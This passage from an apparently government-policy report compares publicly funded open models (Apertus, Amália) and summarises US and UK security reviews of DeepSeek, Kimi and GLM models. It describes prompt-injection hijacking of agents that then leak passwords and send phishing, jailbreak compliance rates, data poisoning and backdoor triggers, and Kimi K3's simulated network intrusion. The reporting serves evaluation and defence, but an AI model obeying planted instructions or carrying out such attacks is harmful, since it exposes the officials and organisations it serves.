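heise reports far larger sums for KIPITZ, with a budget of €1.7 million for 2026 and an estimated €40 million for hardware. Over five years, the hardware would cost about €670,000 a month, the price of 35 million hosted requests in this example. Whether KIPITZ saves money depends on how many of Germany's civil servants use it and how often.

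## Publicly funded open models: Switzerland's Apertus and Portugal's Amália

Two European governments have paid for models that are more open than Llama, Gemma or Qwen, whose developers withhold the training data. Researchers trained Switzerland's Apertus, a large model, from scratch and published the weights, the code and the means to rebuild the training data. Portugal's Amália is smaller and adapts an existing European model. Both trail the best open-weight models on most tests, so a government that chooses either one accepts a less capable model in exchange for knowing more about where it came from.

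### What published training data allows

Suppose a ministry finds that its model gives a slanted account of a border dispute. With only the weights, the ministry can measure the slant and try to train it away, but to find the source it needs the training data, where it can search for the place names and read the passages the model learned from. The same kind of search shows whether the data contains a particular novel, or the questions of a public test, in which case a high score on that test means little.

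Searching the training data works less well for finding poisoned text, which someone plants to give a model hidden behaviour, because an auditor needs some idea of what to look for among trillions of words. The Apertus team added a small amount of artificial poisoned text to its training data and published it, so researchers can study its effects on a model whose training history they know.

Finding a text in the training data does not prove that it caused an answer. The direct test is to retrain the model without that text, which costs far too much for a large model. Auditors can check the developers' account of the training more cheaply if the team also publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An auditor can start from one checkpoint, briefly run the published code on the published data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences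 are normal, but a large one would suggest that the developers used other data or settings. Without this check, outsiders have to trust that the published list of data is complete.

### How Apertus was made

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. The training used up to 4,096 GPUs at once. Running that many for 100 days would take about 10 million GPU hours, which would cost about €20 million at an assumed price of €2 an hour, excluding staff.

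The team published the weights, checkpoints, training code and tests under permissive licences. It also published scripts that download and filter the training data from public collections, so anyone who wants the full text has to run them. If an owner withdraws a collection, later auditors may not be able to rebuild that part of the data.

Apertus 1.5 followed on July 24, 2026, according to CSCS (2026). The team trained the original models further, and the new versions accept images and audio as well as text. In its model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative promised a technical report, training pipelines and checkpoints "in the coming weeks", so on the day of release auditors did not yet have all the material that "open" implies.

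### Opt-outs and personal data

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages not to collect. Developers who respect these files usually apply the version in force when they collected the page. Hernández-Cano and colleagues instead took the January 2025 files for up to two million of the largest sites and applied them to everything collected since 2013. If a newspaper blocked AI companies in 2024, they also removed its articles from 2015. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

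If a site had no robots.txt file, the team took that as consent and used its pages. Rudi Belotti, an official in the canton of Ticino, said the data had been "released for AI training". That is true of some of it, but most of the owners just hadn't objected.

The filter for personal data replaces email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, but it leaves names and home addresses in place, and the team did not apply it to mathematics or code. To make the model less likely to reproduce its training text, the software also leaves about 2% of tokens out of the error calculation during training, so the model never learns a passage quite word for word. The researchers tested this by planting passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data up to 128 times each, and found that the model's ability to reproduce them stayed low.

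People can ask the developers to delete their personal data, and the developers then update their filters for the next release. Because the model has no output filter, they advise users to download new weights every six months. A canton that follows this advice has to repeat its tests twice a year. If it keeps the old version, that version may still contain personal data that the new one leaves out.

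### Performance and use in Switzerland

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the first version of Apertus with other models, including OLMo 2, an American model that is also fully open.

| Test (score in %) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| School mathematics | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Programming | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
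| Following instructions | 75.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.3 |
| Common sense, many languages | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

Apertus did best on tests of common sense across many languages, but Meta's Llama did better on questions about Switzerland. OLMo 2, which is also fully open, beat Apertus on knowledge and mathematics with fewer than half as many weights, so full openness explains only part of the gap between Apertus and its rivals. The researchers note that most rivals had extra training that improves mathematics and programming.

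Version 1.5 is better, but users still find it behind other open-weight models at multi-step tasks, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that Apertus, though open, reproduces biases already present in commercial systems. Because the data is public, researchers can at least look for the source of those biases.

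The clearest example of a Swiss public body using Apertus is the canton of Ticino, whose staff translate sensitive documents between Italian, German, Ukrainian and other languages. Employees may use online tools such as DeepL, but they sometimes have to remove personal details by hand first. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a replacement that runs in the canton's own data centre. A local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Apertus for translation, and the canton planned a first trial with about 100 employees. By July, EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* described the service as running.

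Ticino had been testing a tool based on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, so it already controlled the hardware and the weights. Belotti said Apertus's openness was an important reason for switching.

In Artificialy's own tests, the small Apertus scored 90% before fine-tuning and 94% after, while Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4%. The 94% score is a good sign for the tool, but it doesn't show that Apertus is the better starting point, because Llama Scout apparently had no such fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the small Apertus scored slightly lower than Llama Scout, and the large one, at 92%, scored slightly higher.

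Use beyond Ticino is harder to measure. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, told Ibrahim there had been at least 70 outside deployments and four million downloads, but a download may only mean that one person tried the model once.

### Amália

Portugal's government launched Amália on July 1, 2026. It cost €5.5 million from the country's recovery plan, and the government will spend another €1.5 million by 2027 on improving the model and its infrastructure, according to *Governo lança Amália, modelo linguagem aberto de IA para "soberania digital"* (Amado, 2026). Amália is meant to write European Portuguese, which most models confuse with the much more common Brazilian variety.

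*AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built Amália from EuroLLM-9B, a fully open model for European languages. They repeated the last phase of its training with more data, about 107 billion tokens in all. Portugal's public web archive, Arquivo.pt, supplied 195 terabytes of old web pages. After the team removed Brazilian sites, duplicates, poor-quality text and some personal data, 5.8 billion tokens remained, about 5% of the mixture. They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers.

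The three final training runs took about 26,000 GPU hours on machines that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center provided. At €2 an hour, that would cost roughly €52,000, less than 1% of the budget, though failed runs and experiments would add to it. Adapting an existing model takes much less computing than training one from scratch, so most of the money can go to people and data.

The team calls Amália fully open. Its report lists the size and the licence or source of each fine-tuning dataset and explains how the researchers filtered the archive. The team has also released new tests of European Portuguese. *AMALIA-VL* (2026) promises to release the weights, data and pipelines for a later version that reads images.

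| Test (score out of 100) | Amália | EuroLLM-9B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing European, not Brazilian, Portuguese | 95.9 | 70.5 | 88.3 | 18.9 |
| Knowledge of how Portuguese works | 43.6 | 38.5 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| National school exams, multiple choice | 68.4 | 55.2 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| School mathematics | 52.4 | 52.5 | 79.2 | 77.6 |

Amália writes European Portuguese, as its makers intended, whereas a letter from Qwen will probably read as Brazilian even when a citizen asks for European Portuguese. But Gemma comes close to Amália in this respect, and both Gemma and Qwen do better than Amália on the Portuguese school curriculum.

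In September António Leitão Amaro, a government minister, said the Amália prototype would move to public service counters, according to Jornal Económico's *Modelo de IA Amália vai ter capacidades adicionais para ajudar no atendimento público* (2026). Staff there have to give people correct information about their own cases, so a model that writes good Portuguese but has less factual knowledge will need reliable documents to work from.

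### Adapting a foreign model

SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore. The programme trained the first ones from scratch in 2023, then adapted Llama and Gemma, and in November 2025 released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a stronger base than it could easily have trained itself. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights but not its training data. If the adapted model gives a slanted account of the South China Sea, AI Singapore can train it to correct the slant but cannot check whether the slant came from Qwen's training data. Ukraine faces the same limit because it is building its national model on Gemma.

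AI Singapore has also made a version of SEA-LION from Apertus. Leslie Teo, who works there, told Ibrahim that full openness matters for research when "you need to know exactly what data was used". Teo also said that open developers have to go without some data, which makes their models weaker. AI Singapore maintains versions built on several base models, so it can use the strongest for applications and the most open for research.

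Even the fully open models have parts that outsiders can't trace, because their developers used open-weight models as teachers and judges. The Apertus team wrote a charter of 11 principles for answers on controversial topics. It surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. The team then used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score possible answers from 1 to 9 on how well they fitted the charter, and trained Apertus to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Anyone can read the charter and repeat the scoring, but nobody outside Alibaba can check what shaped Qwen's scores.

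| Model | Starting point | What outsiders can't trace |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | None; trained from scratch | What shaped the judgement of the Qwen and Llama-based models that scored its answers |
| Amália | EuroLLM-9B, fully open | What shaped the Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen models that wrote or sorted some of its examples |
| SEA-LION on Qwen | Qwen3-32B, open-weight | Nearly everything the model learned before AI Singapore received it |

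The gaps in Apertus and Amália are much smaller than the one in the Qwen version of SEA-LION. They mostly affect the style and values of the models' answers. An auditor can read the examples Gemma generated for Amália, even without knowing why it generated them.

### The EU AI Act's rules

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and offers it in the EU. The Act applies to Apertus even though Switzerland is not in the EU. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations. The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models, such as Qwen3, have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,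 whichever is higher.

A provider normally has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

The EU AI Act exempts open-source providers from preparing technical documentation and from giving information to companies that build on their models, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and share the model for free, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They don't have to publish the training data, so an open-weight model trained on undisclosed data can get the same exemption as Apertus. The required summary describes the kinds of data and names the most heavily used websites, but it is too general to search for a particular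 text. The Swiss AI Initiative publishes documentation for the Act despite the exemption.

The relief ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb. Apertus 1.5 has 70 billion weights and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 70% of the threshold. A model of that size would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. Apertus 2.0, which the team plans for 2027, could therefore lose the relief if training continues to grow.

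Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original model, and the new provider's duties then cover only the modification. Ticino's fine-tuning is far below that threshold. Amália's developers added about 107 billion tokens of training to a model already trained on a few trillion, so they are probably well below it too. Almost any ministry that fine-tunes a model will also fall below it.

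This spares small agencies a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the model has changed. Even light fine-tuning can damage a model's safeguards, and these rules don't require anyone to report it. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, apply whichever model an agency uses.

### Whether they are good enough

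In his July column *Amália*, the economist Pedro Lino (2026) raised the main objection to the model by asking, before Portugal spends more on it, what concrete problem it solves better than existing alternatives. In Switzerland, Federico Magnolfi, whose company Artificialy sells tools based on Apertus, still estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

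When version 1.5 was released, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in EPFL's announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". That is a reasonable position, since plenty of office work does not need the strongest model. In the German MÖVE tests, a 9-billion-weight Gemma model handled routine administrative texts about as well as much larger models. But this result also weakens the case for Apertus, because a canton can run Gemma on its own servers too. A public model is worth choosing only if it performs nearly as well as other open-weight models at the task in question and offers something they lack.

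The test scores suggest that Apertus is close enough for translation in Ticino. Answering citizens' questions is harder. The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, its search tool for questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus after 8 months* concludes that Apertus and the model it was compared with both "get the job done". But Liip told Ibrahim that even version 1.5 lags on faithfulness, meaning how far the sources support every part of an answer, and that it had not yet used Apertus for clients. Other software contributed to some errors. A wrong figure for Zurich's population, for example, was partly due to the search system, which had picked an outdated source. A wrong appeal deadline matters to a resident whichever component caused it, so Portugal should test the whole system before it uses Amália at public counters.

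Amália's results partly answer Lino's question. Amália writes European Portuguese better than the alternatives, so the government could reasonably use it for letters and plain-language notices. For questions that depend on knowledge or calculation, Gemma would probably work better, and the government could adapt it to European Portuguese for a similar sum.

The stronger argument for public money is that it pays for things a single agency would not buy. One ministry has little reason to search Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens, but if university researchers do it, every user of the model benefits. Switzerland also now has people who know how to train a large model, which would matter if foreign developers stopped releasing weights. Neither benefit requires a ministry to use Apertus where it gives worse answers. A ministry can test it on its own documents against the best open-weight model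 its servers can run, and use Apertus where the difference is small.

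## US and UK security reviews of DeepSeek and Kimi

Many of the strongest models that a ministry can run on its own servers come from China. American and British government testers have examined several of them since 2025, and US lawmakers have used the results to argue for restrictions. The testers found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's 2025 models. One later Chinese model did much better, and the reviews of others did not include the tests that matter most to an agency. The most worrying recent results concern what a criminal could do with a Chinese model, and banning the model from government offices would not prevent such misuse.

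### The 2025 tests of DeepSeek

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its review of the Chinese developer DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Three of the American models were closed (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4), and one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the testers ran DeepSeek's weights themselves rather than using its online service, so the results describe roughly what an agency would get by self-hosting.

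One set of CAISI tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow instructions hidden in the emails, web pages or files it reads. For example, an email might tell an agent summarising an official's inbox to send the official's password to an outside address. CAISI planted instructions like this in a simulated environment. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents based on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In one test that Ticong describes, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for the American models.

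American models can be hijacked too. In a public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and CAISI reports that at least one attempt succeeded against each model. An agency should therefore limit what any AI agent can access, whoever made the model.

CAISI also made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. This difference matters for a public chatbot, which strangers will try to misuse. It matters less for a tool that only civil servants use, and it hardly affects criminals, who can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

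CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted how often their answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims promoted by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American models did, though most answers repeated none. On one set of questions, Ticong reports, DeepSeek V3.1 followed the party's line in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. The testers ran the weights on other machines, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused this.

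In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The share of code with such vulnerabilities rose from 19% for neutral requests to 27%, although the location had no bearing on the programming task. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. It did not think DeepSeek had trained the model to sabotage such code.

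An agency could easily miss a fault like this. If an asylum office used R1 to write a database for Uyghur applicants, tests on ordinary programming tasks would show only the lower rate. The office would need to repeat those tasks with its real subject matter in the request, and have someone review the code in any case. CrowdStrike's result concerns sensitive subjects, so it does not establish the broader claim by Senator Cotton's office that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the user is American.

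### What the later reviews covered

DeepSeek has since replaced all three models, so the 2025 rates do not describe its current ones. CAISI has reviewed newer Chinese models, but none of the later reviews in this table repeated the full set of tests.

| Model | Review published | Capability | Hijacking | Safeguards | State narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
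| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyberattacks only | No | In part | No |

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. CAISI found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 at programming and cyber tasks that take several steps. Its political slant depended heavily on the language of the question. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, the same share as for the most censored DeepSeek model. The figure was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. These figures are not comparable with those for V3.1, because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions. A ministry that tested the model only in English would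 miss most of the slant. Singapore, where some public information is in Chinese, has more reason to check for it than Portugal.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the hijacking results can change. The testers gave agents a simulated workspace with emails, calendar entries and documents. They tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the most effective one for each model and kind of task, and measured its success on new examples. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

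Known attacks are a weak test, however. When CAISI designed new attacks for an earlier Claude model that had resisted the known ones, they succeeded far more often. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that keeps adjusting its attacks to the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models in the test but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models, but the result still shows that a Chinese open-weight model need not be as easy to hijack as R1-0528.

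GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without a stated malicious purpose.

### Kimi K3 and the simulated network

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published a joint review, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

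In the main test, the evaluators gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network called The Last Ones and directed it to attack. The network has about 20 computers in four sections. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the model explores the network, breaks into a website, steals passwords and uses them to move from machine to machine. It then tampers with the system that builds the company's software and finally copies out data. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

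Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the American models' lead over Kimi K3 in skill is larger than the difference in step counts. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two best closed models had done so in six and seven.

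The evaluators also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. The American models achieved arbitrary code execution, meaning they could run any code, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

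UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The test may overstate its chances in practice, because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that was built in deliberately. But a real attacker can try repeatedly. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and if that were its true success rate, 20 independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to establish that rate, though, and a real company might notice the first attempt.

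### Danger to others and safety for the agency

These scores show how useful Kimi K3 would be to an attacker. They say little about whether an agency can run it safely, because the evaluators instructed the model to attack, which an agency using it to summarise planning applications would not do. The agency's security team might want a model with a high score, since the skills needed to break into a network also help defenders find its weak points before attackers do.

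An attacker who hijacks an agency's own agent could do more damage from inside a ministry with a model that can work through half of a 32-step attack than with a less capable one. An agency would therefore want to know how easily Kimi K3 can be hijacked, but neither Kimi review includes that test. Until someone publishes results, the agency would have to run the test itself.

Most victims of an AI-assisted attack have no say in which model the attacker uses. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October using a Chinese hacking tool that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek inside the banks would not have stopped this. Cost does not deter attackers much either. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full 100-million-token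 attempt on a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with either of two Claude models. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a weaker attacker than GLM-5.2, but someone could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude attempt.

UK AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar skills reach everyone without safeguards. AISI put the gap in cyber skills at 4 to 7 months in summer 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. Moonshot has since tried to limit the danger by filtering hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but copies of Kimi K3 remain in circulation.

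### Three risks that bans combine

Australia and several US states banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Australia's order covered DeepSeek's products, apps and web services. A blanket ban is simple to enforce, but it doesn't distinguish between three risks: that data will reach China, that the weights contain flaws or political slant, and that the state will come to depend on a rival's developers. How much each risk applies depends on how the agency uses the model.

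| Use of a Chinese model | Data reaches China | Flaws or slant in the weights | Dependence on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or service | Yes | Yes, and the developer can change the model | For daily access and new versions |
| Rented from a host outside China | No, but the host receives it | Yes | For new versions and licence terms |
| Self-hosted | No, if the network is closed | Yes, but the agency can test and retrain | For new versions and licence terms |

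Self-hosting a model avoids the risk of sending data through the vendor's app. The House Select Committee on China (2025) warned in a report that DeepSeek's app "siphons data back" to China. Model weights can't do this on their own, but the software that runs them could, so an agency has to check that software. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a flaw in a widely used program for loading models, which let a malicious settings file run an attacker's code. A hijacked agent with internet access could also send data out. An agency can keep data from leaving in either case by cutting the machines off from outside networks.

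A model's flaws and slant are in its weights, so self-hosting does not remove them. CAISI observed the slant in DeepSeek's models on its own machines, and CrowdStrike got the weaker code from weights it ran itself. An agency can test for known problems and retrain the model to reduce them. Cotton's office also warns of backdoors in Chinese weights and says that audits give limited assurance. The concern is fair, because a test will miss a backdoor if the inputs never include its trigger, but it applies to models from any country.

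Slant and hidden faults matter more for some tasks than for others. Ukraine's economy ministry uses a Chinese Qwen model on servers in Ukraine to read the text in scanned licence applications. An official can check the result against the scan, and a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party's views on Taiwan hardly affects how a model reads a diploma. The same model would be a poor choice for drafting briefings on China.

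Dependence is harder to judge. The report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China compares Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees say Chinese developers are selling below cost, with state support, to create the same kind of reliance. Adoption is certainly wide. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models that developers had built from Alibaba's Qwen.

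The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. An agency that self-hosts Qwen keeps a working copy even if Alibaba stops publishing weights, and it can switch models without physically replacing equipment if its software was designed for that. The committees reply that companies adapt and rename models and build them into other products, so owners may not know what they have, and that replacing a model can take months. That is a good reason to keep an inventory. The agency would still depend on future releases, which Beijing could restrict, and on licence terms. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence puts extra conditions on some large commercial services but exempts internal use, meaning use that gives no outsider the model or its answers. A ministry's drafting tool would qualify for the exemption, but a public chatbot probably would not, so the ministry would need to check whether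 any of the conditions applied.

### Criticisms of the reviews

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and the department's presentation of the DeepSeek review invited suspicion. Commerce Secretary Lutnick introduced it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", declared that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Nine months later he signed the order that cut foreign users off from two Claude models, so foreign governments could make the same argument against relying on American AI.

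The review found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, did the same work as the best DeepSeek model for 35% less. Some critics thought the comparison was unfair. Crypto News Navigator objected that DeepSeek had just released newer models and cut its prices by more than half, and that the review didn't mention that users can install DeepSeek's weights themselves. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the full report explains why it used a smaller American model and notes that the cost comparison has limits.

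CAISI made a better cost comparison in its review of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It chose the American model by a stated rule, which excluded any model that performed significantly worse or had a significantly higher price per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, and DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Neither comparison includes the cost of self-hosting.

CAISI also fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results. DeepSeek's own figures had put the model about two months behind the leading American models, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's list, which included private tests. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable, because developers can choose tests on which their models do well. But outsiders can't repeat the private tests, and CAISI chose the whole list. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

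CAISI has published results that favor Chinese companies, such as V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which is the best evidence against simple bias. The British results also agree with the American ones. CAISI and UK AISI each found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, although UK AISI rated it lower on long simulated attacks. Britain is a close American ally, so its results are not a neutral check, but any government can download the weights and run the public tests.

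The reviews' choice of topics is more open to objection than the accuracy of their scores. President Trump's AI Action Plan tells CAISI to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI, so CAISI measures how often models repeat Chinese state narratives. An Indonesian ministry might also want to know how American models describe American foreign policy, which these reviews don't measure.

The reviews also emphasise the gap between the Chinese models and the best American ones, most of which are closed. An agency that has decided to self-host needs to compare models it can download. In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks. In late 2025, an agency that ruled out Chinese models for security reasons could therefore have ended up with a noticeably weaker model. Newer American open-weight models such as Amazon Ergo have since changed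 the choice.

These reviews also made limited use of the open weights. CAISI used them to run GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers without asking Z.ai. It had to use the vendors' services for the closed American models, and it presumably needed the vendors' help to switch off the outer safeguards for the capability tests. But the published results cover only the models' behavior, and CAISI did not report examining their internal activity.

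### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

As of autumn 2026, the United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower policy of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American alternatives.

The strongest measure under discussion is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with certain goods and technology. In the summer, Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* said the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies. By mid-October, the administration had not listed any developer over the copying allegations behind this threat. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) suggests that a listing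 would in effect bar American companies from using a developer's models without a licence. Z.ai's case makes this doubtful, because CAISI itself downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face although the company is already on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also raised the possibility of sanctions, which could reach further.

The copying allegations are about distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of large-scale distillation of American models, in breach of their terms of use. China's Commerce Ministry has rejected such allegations. If the allegations are true, American companies have a serious grievance, but distillation does not make a downloaded model more dangerous to the agency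 running it. The allegations matter to a foreign ministry mainly because they could lead to sanctions affecting its supplier.

A milder plan would make American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed it. Airbnb, for example, would have to say on its website that its customer service agent runs on Qwen. Reuters, which broke the story in November, could not tell whether the idea was gaining support, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

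A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones moved forward in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The two House committees released their report on November 20. Its recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, punishing illicit distillation and working with allies. The committees found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the right price, which helps explain why American companies keep choosing Chinese ones.

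Much of the technology industry opposes broad limits. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of July 24, 2026, asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It acknowledges that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need capable models too and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. The letter never mentions China, so it is stronger evidence of support for open weights in general than for Chinese ones.

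Greenberg reports that the first 25 signatories did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI and Google joined later. So did CrowdStrike, despite its findings about DeepSeek's code, and DoorDash, one of three companies whose use of Chinese models the House committees examined. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia, which led the letter with Microsoft according to Fortune (2026), sells chips that run both open and closed models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the world needs both.

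Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on July 27 that the company had never called for a ban. He described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for the most powerful models, open or closed, as well as tighter chip export controls and action against large-scale distillation. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, and it would gain if rivals could no longer distil its products. Even so, a rule based on a model's capabilities addresses the danger that the Kimi K3 tests measured more directly than a rule based on the developer's nationality.

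The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for business software companies, asks the US government to judge the AI systems it buys on performance, security and fitness for purpose, without excluding those built on open models. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, makes the request in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem*. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the group took its case to lawmakers in early December.

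BSA also wants official guidance on checking where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it. A government needs this even if it bans Chinese models, because it may already be using one inside a product it bought. Cotton's office says defence contractors write software for the Pentagon with Cursor, a programming tool whose coding agent is based on Kimi. A ban on a department's own devices would not cover a contractor's tools. To find Chinese models in those tools, the department would have to make suppliers declare the original model behind each product, including any they have fine-tuned or renamed.

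## Experiments in finding hidden behaviour in a model

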